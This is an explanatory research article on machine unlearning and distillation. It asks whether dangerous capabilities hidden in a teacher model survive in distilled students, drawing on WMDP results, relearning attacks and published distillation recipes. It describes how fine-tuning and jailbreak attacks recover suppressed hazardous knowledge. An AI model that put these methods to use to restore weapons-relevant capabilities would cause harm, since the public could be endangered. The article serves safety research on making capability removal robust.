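# Distillation before deployment and the survival of removed capabilities

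## Distillation, unlearning and the difference between hiding and removing a capability

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it mainly to save money, since a small student is cheaper to run than a large teacher. Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove a chosen capability from a finished model without affecting its other abilities. A developer might, for instance, want a model that can teach undergraduate biology but cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

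A developer may apply unlearning to a large model (the teacher) and then distil it into a smaller model (the student) for release. The student's capabilities depend partly on how unlearning changed the teacher. Most published evidence suggests that the common unlearning methods stop a model from showing a capability but leave it in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### How distillation works

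A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into probabilities for the next token. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities sum to one. To produce text, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

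Imagine a vocabulary of just three tokens and the text "The cat slept on the". Here are some invented numbers for the next token:

| Next token | Teacher | Student at the start | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| roof | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| piano | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Then

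KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. At the start this comes to 0.70·ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.20·ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.30), or about 0.20. After some training it is about 0.007, and it reaches zero only when the two columns agree exactly. Distillation repeats this calculation at every position in a large body of text and nudges the student's weights, step by step, in the direction that shrinks the average. The teacher's weights do not change, and they do not enter the formula. Only its outputs do.

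The teacher's full column of probabilities is a soft label. A hard label is only the text that the teacher produced, in this case perhaps the single word "sofa". (Both terms appear in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015).) A soft label holds much more information. A second teacher that gave "roof" 0.29 and "piano" 0.01 could easily write "sofa" as well, and that one word would not be enough to tell the two teachers apart. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) makes the same point about image classifiers, where a high probability for several classes means the image probably lies near the boundary between them, which the class label alone does not reveal.

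Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the standard recipe in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They divided the scores by a number greater than one, the temperature, before applying softmax. This flattens the distribution and gives unlikely tokens more influence on the student. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's column above becomes roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Their loss was a weighted average of two cross-entropies, one against the soft labels and one against the correct answers. Cross-entropy against soft labels equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so minimising either has the same effect on the student. Later variants still compare the two models token by token but change where the text comes from. In on-policy distillation, for example, the student generates the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities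 on it.

### Why remove a capability instead of training a refusal

Developers usually handle dangerous requests by training the model to refuse them. Lee, Foote and colleagues point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that this training discourages the model from using a capability on common inputs but leaves the capability intact. An attacker can then access it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the refusal, or with fine-tuning, further training on a small dataset the attacker chooses. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that even a successful jailbreak would yield nothing useful if the model no longer had the knowledge.

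One could also keep the dangerous material out of the training data. This is the cleanest solution in principle, but Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to audit and precisely filter data at the scale that language models need. Unlearning needs far less labelling. In their experiments, the labelled examples amounted to less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

The case for removal is strongest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. A company that serves a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a bad version. It can also let customers fine-tune the model and then, as Li and colleagues suggest, run unlearning on the result before serving it. A developer can't apply these safeguards to copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*,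 warn that any downstream user of an open-weight model can undo current unlearning with minimal fine-tuning. Closed models can be vulnerable too. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, count a customer with access to a company's fine-tuning service among the possible attackers.

Much security knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so removing it also hurts honest users. Li and colleagues therefore propose giving vetted researchers the original model and everyone else the unlearned one.

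### Three unlearning methods

An unlearning method needs examples of the capability to remove, called the forget set, and examples of what to keep, called the retain set. Lee and colleagues picked three methods to represent the main approaches. The methods differ in what they do to the model on the forget set.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. Its objective is

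loss = −(cross-entropy on forget set) + (cross-entropy on retain set).

Suppose "The cat slept on the sofa" belongs to the forget set. GradDiff lowers the probability of "sofa", which ordinary training would raise. As that probability drops from 0.70 to 0.01, the token's cross-entropy rises from −ln(0.70), or 0.36, to 4.6. The cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the retain term has to limit damage to the rest of the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, multiply the retain term by a coefficient that sets the balance between forgetting and retention. The objective doesn't specify which tokens should gain the probability that "sofa" loses.

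Maximising entropy (MaxEnt) does settle it. The objective is

loss = (KL divergence between the model's output and a uniform distribution, on forget set) + (cross-entropy on retain set).

On forget examples, the target assigns a probability of one third to each token in the toy vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The teacher's distribution in the table has an entropy of 0.80, while the uniform target has 1.10, the maximum for three tokens. A model that matches the target gives no hint of which answers are right or wrong.

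Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, works on the inside of the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its activations. Write h(t) for the activations of token t at one chosen layer and h₀(t) for the same activations in the original model. RMU draws a random direction u, keeps it fixed throughout, and minimises

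‖h(t) − c·u‖² averaged over forget tokens + α · ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² averaged over retain tokens,

where c sets how far to push and α how strongly to protect the retain set. On hazardous text the activations grow large and point in a meaningless direction, and the later layers cannot make sense of them. Li and colleagues found it enough to update three layers. They also drew an uncomfortable inference from this: with so little of the network altered, RMU perhaps obscures knowledge more than it unlearns it.

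### The WMDP benchmark

To measure such methods, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The questions cover precursors and neighbouring topics rather than the most dangerous facts, on the theory that a model without this knowledge would lack the dangerous facts as well. Li and colleagues tested the theory on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish, and accuracy was close to that on the public set both before and after unlearning. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

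RMU did well on this test. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2. The score on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1, although scores fell heavily in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. An automated jailbreak that worked on the larger Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, but it was tested on just one prompt from each field.

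### What fine-tuning brings back

A model without the knowledge would score near 25 per cent, and so would a model that still had the knowledge but had stopped using it in its answers. The second case is called suppression, and the knowledge that remains in the weights is called a latent capability.

Deeb and Roger formally distinguish removing a fact from hiding it. Their definition uses a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning process. The process has removed the fact if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero. This means that the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way if the true answer had been 1949.

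Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so researchers use relearning attacks, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on forget data and measure how fast the capability returns. Lee and colleagues run the attack at several learning rates and use the result of the most successful one. They compare the unlearned model with an oracle model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material. Unlearning is robust if the unlearned model regains the capability about as slowly as the oracle learns it.

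The fine-tuning in such attacks may teach the knowledge afresh. Hu and colleagues addressed this problem in June 2024 by fine-tuning on harmless text. They took public articles related to WMDP questions, had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them, and made sure that the paragraphs did not answer any test question. A second model then graded free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In one set of runs, the original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Its score fell to 1.09 after unlearning by gradient difference and rose to 5.2 after relearning. RMU held up better in one respect. Hu and colleagues easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but could not get it to complete sentences on the hazardous topics.

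They also ran a toy experiment that suggests why relearning from harmless text works. They trained a model on lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", unlearned the lists, and fine-tuned on text that stopped at "Anthony". With seven repetitions of the pair in the original data and 17 steps of relearning, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test, though "Mark" never appeared in the relearning text. With one repetition, it never produced the pair. The unlearning had made each name improbable but left the link between them in place.

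In October 2024, Deeb and Roger built a stricter test. They split a set of independent facts into two parts, T (628 facts) and V (157 facts), unlearned both, retrained the model on T alone and tested it on V. Since the facts in T give no information about those in V, any recovery on V must come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on V returned to at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same retraining, whether the unlearning method was RMU, gradient difference or training on wrong answers. For facts that the experimenters had added by fine-tuning, recovery stayed below 35 per cent for gradient difference and wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. Evaluations that first plant facts and then unlearn them may therefore overstate how well a method removes knowledge. The test suits separate facts better than skills such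 as programming, which do not split into independent parts, and a method that hid every fact in a different place might pass it.

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Jakub Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous capabilities of an RMU model by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. They concluded that unlearning was no more robust in this respect than ordinary safety training.

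These results are from 2024, and the older methods look no better in recent work. Xiao and colleagues repeated the T and V test on Llama-3.1-8B with the cybersecurity part of WMDP. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent, and retraining raised it back to 54.6 per cent. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, and they attribute the weakness to unlearning mainly shifting the high-variance directions. By their analysis, an attacker who retrains for T steps undoes about 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers a different explanation for relearning from harmless text, in which similarity to the forget set in sentence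 structure matters more than similarity in topic.

Newer methods resist relearning better. When Xiao and colleagues confined unlearning to the low-variance directions and combined this with two other recent techniques, accuracy rose only from 25.9 to 31.6 per cent under the same attack, with MMLU almost unchanged. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) try to slow the attacker by training the model so that harmful fine-tuning starts on a plateau, where each step achieves little. They report better resistance to relearning. Slowing recovery is useful, but it is not removal in Deeb and Roger's sense, and earlier claims of this kind have not held up well under testing. Deeb and Roger attacked RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, using a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by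 fine-tuning the original model. It would be premature to treat 31.6 per cent as the most an attacker can recover before other groups have tested Xiao and colleagues' method as hard.

So a developer who unlearns a teacher with a standard method should assume that the teacher still has the capability. There is some reason to expect distillation to leave it behind, because the student is trained on the teacher's outputs, where a suppressed capability does not show. Lee and colleagues did find that a student with randomly initialized weights largely lacked the capability after distillation. But soft labels carry more information than the text does, and a student that starts from pretrained weights may have the capability before distillation begins. It is therefore unclear how much of a hidden capability a student receives from its teacher.

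## How developers distil models before release

Most public knowledge about distillation in commercial language models comes from technical reports by companies that release their models' weights. Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have all published recipes, which differ in where the student's weights come from, and so in where a capability could survive after being removed from the teacher.

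Training has two main stages, and developers distil in both. In pre-training, a model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. It usually combines fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

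Developers usually distil a model because a smaller one costs less to run. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the familiar goal of distillation. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs 54 gigabytes of memory for its weights at ordinary precision, and the smallest needs 2.

### Distillation in place of ordinary pre-training

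In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's Gemma team described three open-weight models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, or weights (2B, 9B and 27B). The team trained the 27B model in the usual way on 13 trillion tokens of text. It trained the 9B model on 8 trillion tokens and the 2B model on 2 trillion, using soft labels, which means that the target at each position was a larger model's probabilities for the next token. The actual next token was not used in the loss. The team did not name the larger model outright, but it described its aim as distillation "from 27B to 9B".

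Hinton's original loss included a second term that trained the student on the correct answers. The Gemma loss drops this term, so the text supplies only the contexts and the teacher supplies all the prediction targets. If a teacher that had undergone unlearning made useless predictions on a dangerous passage, the student would train on those predictions, even though the passage was in its corpus. With Hinton's second term, the student would also learn directly from the passage.

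The team chose this method because small models gain little from more text. It reported that the latest ones needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1 or 2 per cent. A small model learns more from each token when it trains on soft labels. The team tested this by training a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once normally and once with a 7B teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

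Distillation adds computation because the teacher must also process the training text. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, while running it takes about two. A 27B teacher that labels text for a 9B student therefore adds about as much computation as the student's own training.

The Gemma 2 team did not state how it initialised the students. It probably used random weights, because distillation replaced pre-training. The models also have different dimensions (26 layers in the 2B model, 46 in the 27B), so the team could not have copied the larger model's weights directly into the smaller one, and it described no method for reducing them to fit.

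The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) describes extending the method to all four model sizes, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B. The team also shortened the soft labels, because the vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens and handling a probability for each one at every position takes a lot of computing resources. They sampled 256 tokens per position according to the teacher's probabilities, set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled those of the sampled tokens to sum to one. If the draws are independent, a token with a teacher probability of 0.001 enters the sample about 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶). Over trillions of positions, the student is therefore still trained on many tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability.

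The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) covers models from 2.3B to 31B and describes their pre-training as similar to Gemma 3's. That implies distillation, but the account of pre-training doesn't mention a teacher or the number of tokens. The report is explicit about starting weights only for the 12B model, which the team trained from scratch.

### Distillation after the student's own pre-training

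The Qwen team took a different route. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it described eight models from 0.6B to 235B parameters, and every one of them went through its own pre-training, on about 36 trillion tokens. The flagship models then passed through four post-training stages:

1. fine-tuning on long worked solutions;
2. RL on problems with checkable answers;
3. fine-tuning that combined answers with and without visible reasoning;
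4. RL on more than 20 kinds of task.

The Qwen team distilled six smaller models from larger ones instead of putting them through the four stages. It first trained them on answers written by the teachers (hard labels). Each small model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. According to the team, this took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four stages and gave better results. The comparison leaves out the GPU hours used to train the teachers, but Alibaba wanted those models anyway. The team did not report how many prompts it used. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team applied the same two steps to its lightweight vision models in November 2025.

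DeepSeek used hard labels alone in January 2025. It fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5B to 70B parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and did no RL afterwards. Other companies had pre-trained all six models, so DeepSeek did not control which capabilities they started with.

The same is true, though less obviously, of a small Qwen3 model. If its 36 trillion training tokens included hazardous material, the model may have learned it before distillation began, too early for a carefully unlearned teacher to prevent it.

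Text written by other models can also enter the pre-training data. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and code versions to write textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and programs, and reported trillions of tokens of this synthetic text. Training on such text amounts to distillation with hard labels. A developer who wanted to keep a capability out of the student would have to check these older models as well as the official teacher.

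### How on-policy distillation works

The second step in training the small Qwen3 models is on-policy distillation, which addresses a problem called exposure bias. A student that trains only on the teacher's text never practises continuing its own, which includes mistakes the teacher would rarely make (Tang and Yang, 2026, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*).

In the three-token example from the previous section, the untrained student gave "piano" a probability of 0.30, and the teacher gave it 0.10. The student will therefore write "The cat slept on the piano" three times as often as the teacher. Teacher-written text gives the student little practice at continuing from such sentences, which is where it needs practice most.

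On-policy distillation runs in a loop. The student writes a complete answer to a prompt. The developer then runs the teacher over that answer to get the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position, without the teacher writing anything. The training program compares these with the student's probabilities, adjusts the student's weights and moves on to the next prompt. As the student's answers change during training, so does the text it is trained on. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) puts both kinds of distillation into one formula, in which they differ only in whose text supplies the contexts. It also notes that many companies do not expose their closed models' scores to customers, so an outsider often has to use hard labels.

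Many implementations also swap the two models' places in the KL divergence. With p for the teacher and q for the student, as before, the reverse KL divergence is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) ).

For the untrained student in the example, the reverse KL divergence is 0.23, close to the ordinary divergence of 0.20. The two can also differ widely. For a student that gives "sofa" 0.777, "roof" 0.222 and "piano" 0.001, the ordinary divergence is 0.37 and the reverse is 0.10. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a word that the student almost never writes adds almost nothing to the divergence, even if the teacher would write it one time in ten.

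### Merging specialists into one model

In the recipes of 2024 and 2025, the teacher was normally larger than the student. Reports from 2026 describe another use of distillation, in which the student can be as large as its teachers. Post-training has become so specialised that developers train separate models for mathematics, programming and other subjects. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026) explains that they must then combine these specialists into one deployable model.

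*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek first put each specialist through fine-tuning and RL in its own subject. It then distilled more than ten of them into a single student, and this step replaced the mixed RL stage of its earlier pipeline. The objective is

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student‖expert i),

where wᵢ is the weight given to expert i, and the student writes the text. The aim is for the student to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics and the programming expert on code. According to DeepSeek, this largely avoids the loss of performance that often occurs when developers average the experts' weights or run RL on all subjects at once.

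Computing the full divergence for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens takes substantial computing resources, so earlier implementations often used only the token that the student had written, with ln(p/q) as its reward. In the toy example, the reward is +0.56 for "sofa" and −1.10 for "piano". Over many draws, the reward averages −0.23, which is the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed, but individual rewards vary widely. DeepSeek found that this variation often made training unstable and therefore used the full vocabulary. To save memory, it stored the teacher's last layer of activations, which is far smaller than the list of scores, and recomputed the scores when it needed them. The student therefore learns from complete soft labels rather than truncated ones like Gemma 3's.

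*MOPD* (2026) applied the same idea to a 309B model, which matched or beat the corresponding specialist on most benchmarks. Its smaller experiments, which are more informative about starting weights, used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the student and specialists of the same origin as teachers. Training ran smoothly, and the divergence was low from the beginning, at about 0.04 per token. Replacing the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model with a different distribution of outputs, made training steadily more unstable, and in one version it collapsed around step 18. With teachers of the same origin, comparing only the teacher's most likely tokens worked about as well as the sampled-reward approach. That result is in tension with DeepSeek's complaint about the shortcut, although neither version used the full vocabulary. The relation between teacher and student may matter more than the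 exact form of the loss.

These results give developers a reason to start the student from the same pretrained weights as its specialist teachers. But that is a poor choice for keeping a capability removed, because if the common ancestor had the capability and the developer unlearned it only in the specialists, the student would start with the ancestor's version. DeepSeek did not say which checkpoint its student started from. Random initialisation would make little sense, since on-policy distillation needs a student that can already write something worth correcting.

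Using more teachers also means checking more models. In the training set of *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, the specialist in a question's subject was correct on only 52.9 per cent of samples, while at least one teacher was correct on 65.7 per cent. The method therefore lets every teacher with a verified answer contribute, whatever its subject. This is sensible for accuracy, but removing a capability from the biology specialist would not be enough if the chemistry specialist could answer the same question.

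It is hard to tell how widespread this practice is. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites a report on Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 with "multi-domain on-policy distillation" in its title, so at least one other major developer uses something similar.

### Students made from the teacher's weights

Some students begin as a pruned copy of a larger model. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, such as whole layers or slices of them, and keeps the remaining weights. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 this way in September 2024. It pruned Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the smaller networks with soft labels from the 8B and 70B models to recover the lost performance before post-training. Researchers have continued to work on combining pruning and distillation. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) cites *SlimQwen*, a paper on using both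 in the pre-training of large models.

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with less precision. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes a less obvious use of distillation, which is to prepare models for this rounding. The team fine-tuned each model for about 5,000 steps, using the unrounded model's probabilities as targets. The student is almost a complete copy of its teacher. Four-bit weights shrink the 27B model from 54 gigabytes to about 14.

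Pruning and quantisation take little compute because they keep so much of the teacher model. A latent capability could also survive, since neither process targets it. Pruning might damage it by accident, but Meta trained its pruned models to repair such damage.

### Where a capability could be held

The recipes fall into four groups.

| Pipeline | Documented examples | Student's starting weights | Labels | Where a removed capability could remain |
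|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation in pre-training | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Gemma 3 | Random, by implication | Soft, on 2 to 14 trillion tokens | Teacher's outputs |
| Distillation after separate pre-training | Smaller Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | The student's own pretrained weights | Hard; Qwen3 adds soft labels on the student's text | Student's pretrained weights, teacher's outputs |
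| Merging of specialists | DeepSeek-V4, the 309B model in *MOPD* | Probably a pretrained model related to the teachers | Soft, on the student's text | Shared pretrained weights, outputs of any specialist |
| Compression of the teacher | Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), quantised Gemma 3 | Pruned or rounded copy of a larger model | Soft | Copied weights, teacher's outputs |

Only the first row describes a fresh student like those that largely lacked the unlearned capability in Lee and colleagues' experiments. In the other three rows, the student may have the capability before it is trained on any labels.

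One model can also belong in several rows of the table. Google distilled the smaller Gemma 2 models in pre-training, then fine-tuned them on answers written mostly by a larger model, added on-policy distillation, ran RL based on human preferences, and averaged the weights of several runs. Gemma 3 likewise learned from a teacher's soft labels in pre-training and from a large assistant model afterwards. If a developer used unlearning to remove a capability from only the assistant model, the student would already have trained on trillions of soft labels from a pre-training teacher that still showed that capability.

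The order of the steps also varies. In Gemma 2, RL comes after distillation, while in DeepSeek-V4 the specialists go through RL first and distillation then merges the results. Small Qwen3 models have no RL stage of their own. Any training after distillation could bring a capability back, since Hu and colleagues restored suppressed knowledge with harmless text. Testing the student right after distillation would miss such a recovery, so the developer would need to test the final model too.

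None of these recipes includes applying unlearning to the teacher. The companies rely on filtering instead. The Gemma team filters its pre-training data to reduce the risk of unsafe output, and the Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety to help choose and mix its data. Unlearning before distillation would therefore add a step to current practice, though it would not require a new distillation run in the first row of the table.

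### What closed developers do not disclose

Outsiders know much less about closed models. According to *Gemma 2*, Google also used distillation for Gemini 1.5, and Tang and Yang name Gemini among the pipelines that use on-policy distillation. Neither source identifies the teacher, the amount of data or the student's starting weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published recipes of this kind for small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Low prices and fast responses are consistent with distillation, but a small model trained without it can offer both.

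The documented cases show that several large developers of open-weight models routinely distil them, but not what share of all released models were distilled. Even the open reports tend to be vague about initialisation. Google and DeepSeek publish the loss function, and Google also publishes the number of sampled tokens, but readers have to infer the starting weights for most of the students. Without knowing those weights, an outside auditor could not tell whether unlearning a capability in the teacher could have kept it out of the student.

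## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

When a developer uses distillation instead of ordinary pre-training, as Google did with the smaller Gemma 2 models, the student starts from random weights and gains its capabilities only from the teacher's outputs. In 2025, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether a capability that unlearning has hidden in the teacher reaches such a student. The first used an oracle teacher that had never learned the capability, and the second used teachers that had learned it and then gone through unlearning.

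### The models and the two tasks

The team pretrained its own small models instead of using released ones, so it knew what data each model had seen and could train a true oracle. For each of two tasks, it trained a reference model on all the data and an oracle on the same kind of data without the forget set.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 100 million | About 300 million |
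| Retain set | English web pages | Addition and subtraction |
| Forget set | Korean web pages | Multiplication and division |
| Reference model's training | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | About 100 million tokens of all four operations and English text |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens of addition, subtraction and English text |
| Test of the unwanted capability | Cross-entropy on unseen Korean text | Accuracy on multiplication and division problems |

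All the models are scaled-down versions of Gemma 2 with 14 layers. The arithmetic models are larger because the team wanted results at more than one size.

The language models were weak by current standards. The reference model had a cross-entropy of 4.94 on English, equivalent to choosing among about 140 equally likely tokens (e^4.94) at every step. On Korean it was 3.47, or about 32 tokens. The Korean figure is probably lower because the tokeniser cuts Korean into shorter pieces, which are easier to guess, so it doesn't show that the model was better at Korean.

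For the arithmetic task, a program generated a million problems, some as bare equations and others as word problems built from templates. Multiplication and division used whole numbers from 1 to 20, so only 400 multiplications were possible. The test problems had new wording, but most must have involved products that the reference model had already seen many times. The forget set therefore covers something closer to a times table than to a general ability to multiply.

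### Two students that match an oracle

In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities. One started as a copy of the reference model, which could already predict Korean or multiply, and the other started with random weights. Both trained on the reference model's full data mixture, including the forget set, with KL divergence as the loss. On a Korean page, the target at each position was the next-token prediction of a model trained only on English.

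The divergence approached zero for both students in both tasks, so a test of outputs alone, such as a set of multiple-choice questions, could hardly have distinguished the students from the oracle.

The team then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on the forget set for 500 steps. The student that started as a copy of the reference model regained the capability quickly, while the student that started with random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The copy was faster at every learning rate the team tried.

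This result counts against unlearning methods that work through a model's outputs, such as GradDiff and MaxEnt. The copy was trained to match the predictions of a model that really lacked the capability, a much better target than either method provides, and it trained on the whole corpus instead of a small forget set. It still kept the capability in its weights. The finding applies less directly to RMU, which changes activations inside the network.

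### Why equal outputs can hide different weights

A step of fine-tuning depends on a model's weights as well as its outputs. Imagine a model with just two weights, a and b, whose output is a·b. Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 1 and uses the loss ½(a·b − 1)² with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step then adds 0.1·(1 − a·b)·b to a, and 0.1·(1 − a·b)·a to b. Here are two versions of this model that both start with an output of 0:

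| | Starting weights | Output after one step | Steps to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model | a = 0, b = 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Fresh model | a = 0, b = 0.01 | 0.00001 | About 55 |

One can think of b as the part of the network that computes the answer and a as its connection to the output. In the suppressed model, only the connection is missing, and the first step restores a tenth of the target. The fresh model must learn both parts, and each grows slowly while the other is small.

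The example also suggests why output matching fails to remove the capability. Suppose the model is trained to output 0. Once a reaches 0, the output is correct and the gradient is zero, so training stops no matter how large b still is, and no test of the output could reveal b's value.

Real networks do not divide so neatly into two parts, but *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a late 2025 essay by a member of the team, gives a similar account in words. Pretraining builds structures that are useful for many predictions, and unlearning disconnects some outputs from them. Fine-tuning takes the easiest route and reconnects those outputs to the structures, which are still there.

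The average divergence between the two students' outputs and the oracle's never reached exactly zero, so the copy may have retained small traces of Korean in its predictions, which might help an attacker a little. However, the two-weight model shows that fast relearning doesn't require such traces.

The essay goes further, arguing that it may be impossible to remove a capability from a finished model both robustly and with little compute, because doing so means rebuilding the structure that supports it. The experiment shows only that fine-tuning towards the right outputs was not enough in these two tasks. The team did not test here whether restricting which parts of the network change would do better. Xiao and colleagues' low-variance method may be a counterexample to the essay's claim, if it withstands attacks by other groups.

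### How strong the attack was

A slow recovery means little if the attack was weak. The attack on the language models ran for 500 steps and used about 8 million tokens of Korean, or 0.8 per cent of the Korean text in the reference model's pre-training. The arithmetic attack used about 2 million tokens, some of them ordinary English. For comparison, Łucki and colleagues largely undid RMU with as few as ten examples.

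Lee and colleagues also repeated each attack at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. A low rate barely changes the model in 500 steps, while a high one can damage it, so a defence tested at only one rate may look strong because the rate was wrong.

The team measured each model every five steps and plotted the best result that any learning rate had reached by then. The curve can therefore switch from one run to another, since a high rate might give the best result after 20 steps and a lower one after 400. This represents an attacker who always knows the best rate for the number of steps they can run. That assumption favors the attacker, which makes the students' slow recovery more convincing.

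In the arithmetic task, the oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, learned enough from the attack to reach about 50 per cent accuracy. A student's score of 50 per cent after the attack therefore does not prove that it had kept a latent capability. Distinguishing recovery from new learning requires comparing the student with the oracle.

### Unlearn-and-Distill

An oracle is of no practical use as a teacher, since a developer who had one could simply release it. The second experiment used teachers that a developer could actually produce. The method, which Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill, has two phases:

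1. Apply a standard unlearning method to the reference model.
2. Train a student with random weights to match the result.

In the first phase, the team tried GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU at eight learning rates each and kept the setting with the best balance between forgetting and retention. Unlearning took only 100 steps in the language task and 10 in arithmetic with GradDiff and MaxEnt, and 500 in both with RMU.

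MaxEnt raised cross-entropy on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave equal probability to each of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a cross-entropy of ln(256,000), or 12.45, so the unlearned model's predictions on Korean were close to uniform. In arithmetic, MaxEnt lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75 to 1.25 per cent. Accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell noticeably, from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent.

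GradDiff raised the cross-entropy on Korean to 35.1, far above the level of uniform guessing, so the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. The cross-entropy on English rose to 5.08. In arithmetic, GradDiff was very sensitive to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.000007, the model still solved 83 per cent of multiplication and division problems after unlearning, and at 0.000008 it solved 1.5 per cent.

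RMU had the worst trade-off in both tasks. At its gentlest setting in the language task, it raised Korean to only 7.27 while moving English to 5.46. Stronger settings hid Korean better but damaged English much more.

The second phase used Gemma's distillation method, but with an unlearned teacher. The student had the same architecture as its teacher and trained on the same mixture of text as the reference model, for the same number of updates. That mixture included the forget set, but nobody had to label which text belonged to it.

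For each combination of method and task, the team then attacked the unlearned teacher, its student and the oracle. The published curves plot cross-entropy on Korean (for language) or accuracy (for arithmetic) against the number of relearning steps. A model that is regaining the capability therefore shows a falling curve for language and a rising curve for arithmetic.

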